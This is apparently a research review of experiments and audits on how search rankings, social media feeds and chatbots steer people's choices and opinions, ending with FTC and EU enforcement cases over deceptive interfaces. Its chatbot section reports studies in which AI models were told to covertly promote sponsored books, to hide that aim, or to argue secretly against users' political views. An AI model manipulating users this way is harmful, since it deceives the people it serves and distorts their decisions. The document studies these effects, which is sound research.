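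The designs in these experiments were also fixed, so everyone in the aggressive group saw the same screens in the same order, including people whom a different approach would have persuaded more easily. A ranking system adapts to each person, which could make it more effective than any design in these trials, though the gain from personalisation could also be small.

The subscription experiment, however, shows what happens when a company makes refusal difficult, so it provides little evidence about a results page where every product is one click away and only the order has changed.

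## Experiments and audits on search rankings and feeds

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia ran an experiment that changed only the order of its hotel search results. Some people saw the usual ranking, and others saw the hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them in random order. The random order matters because a normal ranking puts the most suitable hotels at the top, so sales records alone can't show how much of those hotels' sales is due to their quality and how much to their position.

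### Position changes what people look at

In the random lists, hotels in the first five positions were about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels below position twenty. For positions six to ten, the advantage was 2.7 points, and it kept shrinking lower in the list. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position had no measurable effect on whether they booked it.

Position still affected bookings, because people rarely book a hotel whose page they haven't opened. Suppose 1,000 people see a hotel near the top of the list and 90 click on it, but only 30 would near the bottom. If one click in fifteen leads to a booking in either position, the hotel gets six bookings near the top and two near the bottom. These numbers are illustrative, but roughly in line with Ursu's data.

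In Expedia's usual ranking, the top hotels got more clicks and more bookings per click. The advantage in bookings per click disappeared in the random lists, so it probably came from the hotels' quality. An analyst with only the records from the usual ranking would have overstated the effect of position. Ursu estimated that moving down one place cost a hotel the equivalent of $2.64 on average, and the 2018 published version of *The Power of Rankings* lowered this to $1.92. Earlier estimates for hotels, made without random ordering, were as high as $35.

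People might click on the top hotels because they are easier to reach or because they assume the best come first. To tell these explanations apart, Ursu used the fact that Expedia often reserved the fifth, eleventh, seventeenth and twenty-third places on its page for advertisements for an unnamed hotel at a discount. Each advertisement pushed the next hotel down one place without changing its rank among the hotels. People clicked less on hotels displaced in this way, so Ursu concluded that the effort of looking further explains why the top hotels get more clicks.

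Expedia released only searches with at least one click and over-represented those that ended in a booking. The data therefore leave out everyone who saw a randomly ordered list and clicked nothing, which makes them more useful for comparing positions than for estimating how often people click or book.

The same influence can benefit customers. In Ursu's model, ordering hotels by their expected value to the customer would leave the average searcher $28.69 better off than Expedia's ranking did, and Expedia would also sell more rooms.

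### Amazon's ranking of its own brands

A shop that sells its own products alongside those of other companies has a reason to rank its own too high. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021) reports that Amazon's own brands and exclusive products made up 5.8% of the products in its sample but took the top spot 19.5% of the time. In an accompanying survey, only 17% of Americans expected brand ownership to determine which product came first. About half thought the top product was the best-selling, best-rated or cheapest.

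Recommendations on product pages show a similar pattern. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) describes a program that collected more than 100,000 recommendations from the pages of 5,352 battery products, only 17 of them Amazon's own. It found that Amazon's products received an average of 520 recommendations each in sponsored slots and 46 in ordinary ones. An inspector who checked only the ordinary recommendations would have missed most of this promotion.

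Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay found in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* that Amazon's own products ranked higher than products that looked similar on price, reviews and other visible features. The boost was 30% to 60% of what a product gets from a sponsored placement. Comparing similar products helps separate favoritism by Amazon from customers' liking for its products, but it can't rule out differences in quality that the researchers didn't observe.

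The same three economists then ran a field experiment, reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025). 1,579 American shoppers installed a browser extension and picked products on Amazon from categories such as batteries and paper towels. The researchers bought a third of participants one of the products they picked, so that the choices had some consequence. The extension hid Amazon's brands for one group, hid the same number of products at random for another, and left the page unchanged for the rest.

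Hiding a product moves everything below it up the page, so the researchers could compare Amazon's original placement of a product with where the shopper saw it. About half of the link between rank and choice came from position itself, and the rest came from quality that the other data didn't capture. By their estimates, moving a product from first to seventh place would cut its odds of being chosen over a given rival by more than half.

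Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings and didn't search any longer. The researchers used these choices to simulate what would happen if Amazon moved its brands down six places, enough to cancel their apparent advantage. In the simulation, consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, fell by 0.3% because some shoppers like Amazon's brands and would have had to look further for them.

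A ranking can determine which company makes the sale while making little difference to the shopper's welfare. The shopper's changed decision could still count as material distortion under consumer law, but competition law is a more natural fit because the main loser is the rival seller.

The finding on welfare is weaker than the finding on position. It relies on a model with an assumed price sensitivity, and it leaves out sellers who might stop investing, or never enter the market, because Amazon's products rank above theirs. It also covers household goods with many close substitutes, where a poor choice does little harm. One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the analysis.

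### Search order and voting intentions

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked whether the order of search results could also change votes. Their 2015 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, and then researched the election on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first, some saw pages favouring the rival first, and a control group saw a mixture.

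Voting intentions moved towards the candidate favoured by the pages ranked first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This is a relative increase, so if 50 people in 100 initially favour a candidate, a 20% shift brings the number to 60. Many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias, and the researchers could hide it further by placing one page favouring the other candidate near the top.

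The Expedia results help explain how this could happen. People mostly open links near the top, so voters whose top links praise one candidate tend to read different evidence from voters whose top links praise the other.

The main criticism is that the setting was artificial. In the American experiments, participants chose between candidates in an Australian election, about whom most knew very little. They had a few minutes with a single source of information and were asked immediately afterwards how they would vote. Real voters also hear from friends, opponents and journalists over several months. The Indian experiment partly addresses this criticism because its participants were undecided voters during the 2014 national election, and the shift there was smaller. But it still used a mock search engine and measured voting intentions immediately after the search. The experiments are good evidence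 that the order of search results can influence people who know little about the candidates and have just read those results. They don't show how many votes a real search engine could change, or that any search engine has tried to change votes.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Testing a real feed usually requires the company's help, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that companies rarely give it. Meta did help with research on the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly moved some consenting users from the normal feed to a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

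The switch led people to spend much less time on both platforms and to see more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. But the researchers found no significant change in political attitudes or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed the comparison with the chronological feed because Meta had introduced dozens of emergency measures around the election, while the experiment was running. They estimated that these measures reduced the share of untrustworthy news in Facebook's normal feed by about a quarter.

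The experiment was still randomised, so its result holds for the two feeds people used in those months, but the criticism limits how far it can be generalised. Meta had temporarily made its normal feed more cautious, which may have brought the feed's effects on attitudes closer to those of a chronological feed than they were before or after.

### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

Researchers who study feeds without the company's help often use browser extensions. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected posts from the feeds of 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they took the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, with those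 from both feeds mixed together in random order.

The algorithm selected posts that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Reading these posts also made people feel slightly worse about those opponents (by 0.17). All three effects are small to moderate by the conversion used for nudges.

Participants also rated each post by whether they wanted to see posts like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher than the chronological feed's (by 0.06), but they rated its political posts lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preferences conflicted for politics. Stanford's survey of X users suggested a similar conflict for personal values.

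One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten posts each person rated highest out of about twenty collected. The resulting feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan. But hostility fell mainly because the feeds contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A company that adopted this ranking could please its users while showing them more one-sided political content.

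The study measured people's reactions to single posts right after they had read each one and thought about it for a survey. Someone scrolling normally may barely notice the same post, and any dislike of political opponents that it provokes may fade within hours.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether such reactions last beyond the post. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and changed their feeds through a browser extension. They used a language model to check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Hostile posts made up 10.6%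 of what participants saw before the intervention.

Participants saw their normal feed for three days, and then the researchers ran two experiments in parallel for a week. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants, so they saw 91% fewer than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

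Piccardi and colleagues measured the outcome with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both changes also affected anger and sadness during scrolling, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

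The researchers compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. That makes two degrees sound large, but it also reflects how slowly the national average moves. The estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be near zero or about twice the measured one. Still, it is striking that a week of reordering had any effect on an attitude that people tend to hold firmly.

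Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they were telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. It also means users would be unlikely to detect or report such a change if a company made it. Time on X, likes and reposts didn't change significantly, which suggests a platform might show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. However, the study was too small to rule out modest losses.

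### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The extension created a feed that X had never offered. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the two feeds X offered in the summer of 2023, the algorithmic "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. They paid American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

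Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% against 33.4%). An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unmoved. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

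Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes. The group that started on the algorithm was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of change.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants to find out what the algorithm promoted. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

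People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these new follows would still affect what they see after switching back. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Theorists predict a similar drift in users' tastes, but this drift appears in a list of accounts that anyone can inspect.

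### Why the findings differ

The table separates the two directions of the X experiment and shows when each study measured its results.

| Study | What changed | When measured | Hostility to the other party | Views on policy and events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | Over three months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
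| Milli and colleagues | Posts from the engagement feed against chronological posts, Twitter | Right after each post | Higher | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | During the week and just after it | Lower or higher by about 2 degrees | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological to algorithm, X | After seven weeks | No detectable effect | More conservative |
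| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Algorithm to chronological, X | After seven weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The first and last rows agree, and both concern people who were used to an algorithm and then lost it. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed and what they believed, removing it for a few weeks or months might not reverse that influence. The Meta study is therefore good evidence of what happens when long-standing users switch to a chronological feed, but much weaker evidence of how the algorithm had affected them before the switch.

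This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and better educated than those who hadn't. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. For example, a stronger desire for control could affect both someone's choice of feed and their response to losing it. Randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join would be a better test. The explanation may also fit Facebook less well, because many of the accounts in a Facebook feed belong to friends and relatives whom the user didn't meet through the algorithm.

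Differences in the outcome measured explain the fourth row. An opinion about a recent news story is easier to change than loyalty to a party or dislike of its rival, which people may have held for decades. On X, a study that measured only polarisation would have missed the clear effect on opinions about current events.

The effect also depends on what the altered feed replaces. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it reduced uncivil content while increasing political and untrustworthy content. If these changes push attitudes in opposite directions, their net effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of post and left the rest of the feed largely alone, so fewer effects could cancel out. Their result doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile, because they compared it with versions they had built themselves.

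Timing probably also explains some of the difference. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings within moments, when any reaction would be strongest. Piccardi and colleagues found that changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the final survey, while the change in warmth did. It is unknown how long that change lasted.

None of these experiments could detect an effect that reaches everyone at once. If an algorithm promotes angry posts, politicians and publishers may write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Moving a few thousand people to another feed doesn't change what everyone else writes, so comparing the two feeds would miss this part of the algorithm's influence, however many people took part.

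### Audits with simulated accounts

An audit can examine what a system shows people without measuring how it affects them. In one common method, researchers create fake accounts, have them behave in a set way and record the recommendations they receive.

Amnesty International used this method for *Driven into Darkness*, its 2023 study of TikTok. With two partner organisations, it ran more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours on the app, almost half of the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful. That was about ten times the volume shown to accounts that had signalled no such interest. When researchers scrolled by hand, some feeds filled with similar videos, including ones that romanticised suicide, in under half an hour.

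In 2025, Amnesty researchers repeated the manual test in France, again posing as 13-year-olds, with three accounts. They watched sad videos twice, and within about 20 minutes, videos on mental health dominated all three feeds. TikTok objected that the test didn't reflect how real people use the app.

The objection is partly right. The 2023 study's comparison between accounts is strong evidence about TikTok's system, because the accounts differed mainly in what they appeared to watch. It shows that when a 13-year-old's viewing suggests distress, the system can respond by recommending much more of the same material. A company can't dismiss that finding merely because the 13-year-old was invented. But the comparison doesn't show how many real teenagers get such a feed.

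Simulated accounts may exaggerate what real users see because they behave so consistently. A program that rewatches every sad video and skips everything else sends a very clear signal, while a real teenager might watch two sad videos, a football clip and a friend's joke. New accounts also have no history, so the system has little besides a few minutes of simulated viewing on which to base its recommendations.

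A simulated account can also differ from a real user in ways that affect its feed. It has no years of viewing history, no friends who send it videos and no low moods that lead it to search for more disturbing content. A platform may detect the automation and treat the account differently. A real teenager in distress might give stronger signals than the script does, by commenting, searching and following accounts, and could end up with a more extreme feed. The audit can measure only exposure, because an automated account can't become more depressed.

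How a simulated account behaves affects an audit's results. Studies of real YouTube users, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to political extremes step by step. A simulated account that always clicks the next recommendation can reveal that such a route exists, but researchers need data from real viewers to measure how many people take it. They can narrow this gap by having simulated accounts replay real people's viewing histories before following recommendations.

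### Donated data and internal documents

Real users can give researchers evidence about ordinary use that simulated accounts can't. They can record what a platform shows them with a browser extension, or request a copy of their data and pass it on. The X study's content analysis used 268,532 posts from each of the two feeds, all collected from participants' own accounts. Because each participant supplied both feeds, the researchers could compare what the algorithm chose for a person with what that person would otherwise have seen.

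But volunteers aren't typical. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study were younger than those in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. Extensions also tend to require a desktop browser, but many people mainly scroll on their phones. Children and people in crisis are especially unlikely to volunteer, so donated data may be scarcest for the users Amnesty's accounts were meant to represent. And without random assignment, researchers can't separate the algorithm's influence on a donated history from the donor's own tastes.

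Both methods show the system only as it was when researchers collected the data. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm at any time, even during a study, without researchers knowing. X has since published new ranking code with different weights, so the political tilt the researchers measured in 2023 may now be larger, smaller or gone.

Internal documents can reveal changes like these, and also what a company knew. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed documents showing that Facebook had once given an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like, and that its staff had warned that such signals favoured divisive posts. No outside audit could have uncovered this warning, which bears directly on whether the company should have foreseen the harm. But leaks include only some of a company's documents, and the concerns in a memo may rest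 on a weak experiment or relate to a design that the company later dropped.

The most useful internal evidence would be a group of users who had never had the algorithm. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of accounts on the chronological one. Research using this group found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. The research compared what people saw but did not measure their beliefs. A company that kept such a group and surveyed it could measure the effect of first exposure to the algorithm, which outsiders can't measure by switching it off later.

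## Experiments that compare conversation with ranking

Laws that single out chatbots make most sense if conversation influences people more than ranking does. To test that, researchers need to offer the same products through a chat and through a ranked page. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did this with books. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each person picked one title from a catalogue of about 5,500 and expected to receive it.

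Software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Some people used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a row, with the sponsored book first.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
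|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

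Random choice would result in sponsored books being picked 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that only placed sponsored books first added 4.4 points, which could easily be chance (the range implied by the standard errors is about −2 to +10). Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. By the conversion used for nudges, that is an effect of 0.71, almost the same as that of the aggressive dark patterns in the subscription experiment. Most of the influence therefore came from the chatbot's goal rather than the conversational format.

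The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but the conversations that ended with a sponsored choice differed from the others more in how the chatbot treated the alternatives. It added caveats about them or described them briefly and flatly. A ranking can also make rivals less prominent by moving them down the page, but it can't give the customer a reason to avoid them.

This experiment compared a chatbot's hard sell with one of the mildest forms of promotion a ranking can offer. The search page's result implies that each of the top two places attracted only about 15% more choices than any other place on the page. In the Amazon experiment with household goods, moving a product from first to seventh place cut its odds of being chosen by more than half. Readers probably care more about which novel they get than shoppers do about which brand of battery. Unlike a feed, the search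 page also didn't adapt to each reader's clicks.

The stakes were also low, and people may be easier to steer when they don't much mind what they end up with. When offered a dollar in place of the book, roughly two-thirds of people took it, at similar rates in every version. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of those in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar, but most who had turned down the dollar the first time still wanted the book.

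In an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*) had a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 discuss two products with each participant while favouring one. By comparing participants steered towards each product, they estimated that 36% would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. About 39% didn't notice the steering, and it had a weaker effect on those who did. The purchase was hypothetical and nobody saw a ranked page, so the experiment can't show that chat influences people more than ranking does.

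Werner and colleagues argue that it should be, because rankings can't give reasons or learn a person's preferences during a session, although a video feed can learn those preferences.

### Persuasion on political questions

The strongest evidence of how well chatbots persuade comes from politics, where researchers have mostly compared them with people and advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which an AI or a human argued for a position by text. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. This was 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. When participants could donate from a £1 bonus, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7.

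The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. A long article can also contain many claims, and none of the experiments had people read the same material on a static page, so it is unknown how much the back-and-forth added.

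Advertisements are a closer equivalent to ranking because they don't involve a back-and-forth. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But participants in such studies have agreed to have a conversation, which takes much more of their attention than an advertisement does.

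In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks of ordinary use. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used a normal chatbot, and a third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

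Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's algorithm moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations among people new to it. That is over three times the effect of the covert chatbot and a third of the effect of the open conversation. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that a chatbot always influences people more than a feed does.

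### What the results mean for covertness

A law limited to covert influence would not cover some of the strongest effects in these experiments. In the book experiment, the chatbot with warnings and labels persuaded more people than the one that hid its purpose. To hide its purpose, the second chatbot toned down its sales talk, for example by personalising less and describing rival books more fully.

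The eight-week study found a difference in the same direction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot could argue its position only when the subject came up, which may have happened just a few times, while everyone in the open group had a whole conversation about it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much argument people heard.

Covertness is also a poor guide to how strong an influence is, because people overlook weak influence most easily. Participants were worst at detecting promotion on the search page, where it had hardly any effect, so judging by covertness alone would make that page seem the most worrying version.

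Secrecy still matters, because people can resist persuasion better when they know exactly what a system is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because chatbots had already persuaded people on them. Before the chat, some participants saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by at least 2 points each, whereas a simpler label had little effect. The statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average, which makes the uniform result less surprising. The warning in the book experiment was vaguer, which may be why it made no significant difference.

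Disclosing a system's influence may help users of a ranking less than users of a chatbot. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. A ranking usually gives no reasons. It changes which products or posts people compare, so even a user who knows about the influence has no argument to inspect or reject.

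### Strength per exposure and total influence

A system with a strong effect on each person may still have less influence overall than a weaker system that reaches more people. As a first approximation,

choices changed = people reached × change in the share who choose the option

In a hypothetical example, a ranking that raises a product's share of choices by 1 percentage point among 100 million people changes 1 million choices. A chatbot that raises it by 20 points among 1 million people changes 200,000. The chatbot's effect per person is twenty times as large, but it would have to reach 5 million people to change as many choices as the ranking.

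According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Persuaders also have to get people's attention before they can change their minds, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) count both steps when they compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, while a feed already has an audience.

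This may be why strong results in studies haven't led to obvious effects outside them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. That counts against predictions of sudden, dramatic effects, but it is weaker evidence against small shifts across a large population, which nobody would see without a control group.

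Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is reassuring about a campaign's own chatbot, but less so about a company whose general assistant people already use. If covert argument by an assistant shifted opinion by 1 point among 100 million users, it would change 1 million minds, as many as the ranking in the example. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero in a study of this size, so the calculation only shows why a small average effect isn't necessarily harmless.

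The totals can change greatly as effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers estimated that about 14% of the original effect remained. The table applies that 14% to the invented figures.

| Assumption | Choices changed by the ranking | Choices changed by the chatbot |
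|---|---|---|
| Measured immediately | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Both effects fall to 14% | 140,000 | 28,000 |
| Daily use maintains the ranking's effect, but nobody repeats the chat | 1,000,000 | 28,000 |
| Measured immediately, but the chatbot reaches 10 million people | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Whether fading influence matters depends on when people decide. Someone who votes six months after a conversation may have forgotten most of it. The earbuds shopper pays within minutes, so the chatbot's influence can fade by the next morning without affecting that sale.

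The third row assumes that repeated exposure sustains an effect, which is plausible but hard to test. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that a single short article or video clip could influence people for up to a week. They also calculated that detecting a build-up over several exposures would require an unrealistic number of participants. Repetition also makes it harder to count the people reached, since 100 million views may come from 5 million people who each looked twenty times.

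If two parties run equally good chatbots that reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out. A ranking that favours one seller throughout a shop has no rival ranking on the same page to offset it, although its effect would be smaller if shoppers went elsewhere or read independent reviews.

Changed choices also differ in importance. A million people who buy slightly different earbuds may lose almost nothing, while 28,000 who stop taking a necessary medicine could suffer serious harm. The multiplication is useful mainly for showing that a small effect per person doesn't justify ignoring a system with a very large audience.

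### Ranked lists inside a chat

Many shopping products now combine a ranked list with a conversation. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) gives several examples. Amazon's Rufus answers questions and recommends alternatives, ChatGPT's shopping research writes buying guides, and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can also fill a basket and make routine purchases. The travel sites Kayak, Expedia and Booking.com have added or are testing similar tools. These systems typically find candidates, rank them, show a few and write something about each.

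A list can have more influence inside a chat even when nobody is trying to sell anything. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) let people in New York and New Jersey search the same several thousand events through filters, a chatbot or both. Participants could win tickets to the event they chose, and the study measured how much they valued it using a payment method that rewards honest answers. Those who had both tools valued their choice about 22% more than those who had only the chatbot, although the chatbot-only group spent longer searching.

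Chatbot users put their effort into writing requests and then often took one of the first suggestions. They also searched too narrowly because they couldn't see a menu of what was available. People with both the chatbot and filters did about as well as those with filters alone, which suggests that keeping the wider catalogue visible offers some protection against narrow searching.

*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research showing that shoppers reject about six in ten products an assistant suggests. The four in ten they accept could still be an excellent result for a seller, depending on how often shoppers would have picked the same products from an ordinary list.

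Even an accurate shortlist can lead people to choose badly. In an economic model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant recommends the two products that suit a shopper best, and she then gives too much weight to whichever feature stands out. If that feature is price, she may pick the cheaper product and lose more in quality than she saves. Some shoppers in the model end up worse off than they would without the assistant, even though it always recommends their best option. The result is theoretical, but it shows why checking the accuracy of recommendations may not be enough.

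Paid placement can also affect what the chatbot writes. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A "Sponsored" label on a results page covers the whole paid item, but in a chat the label may cover only the advertisement and not the advice below it, which the advertisement can change.

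Suppose the earbud shop's chatbot shows five pairs with pair A first, and adds that some buyers find pair B uncomfortable. Pair A's position is ranking and the remark about pair B is conversation, but a single instruction to favour pair A could produce both. If a duty covered only one of them, the shop could still use the other to promote pair A.

An investigator with access to the system could separate the effects of ranking and conversation by changing the order while keeping the words fixed, and then doing the reverse. The book experiment came close to this by comparing placement alone with placement plus persuasion. The method is harder to apply when one model both selects and describes the products, because changing its instructions can alter both the list and the advice.

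## Enforcement cases over deceptive interfaces

Authorities have already penalised companies for steering people with buttons, page layouts and badges, without any conversation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Amazon over Prime memberships and against Epic Games over purchases in a video game. The European Commission fined X over its blue checkmark. None of these cases was mainly about ranking, although ranking became part of the one against X.

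### Amazon Prime

In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and video. It alleged that Amazon enrolled people without their consent and then made it hard to cancel.

*Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices* (Dabo, 2025) lists the challenged sign-up routes, including a Prime offer page, the page for choosing a delivery option, Prime Video enrolment and a single-page checkout. A shopper about to pay for earbuds could therefore be offered membership first. To refuse, she might have to click a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

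Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while joining took one or two clicks. Business Insider reported in 2022, citing leaked documents, that cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced the process. Amazon revised it shortly before the FTC sued, but the agency alleged that problems remained. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* covers both versions of the process.

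The main legal test came from the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The act applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as with a subscription that renews automatically. The seller must clearly disclose the main terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

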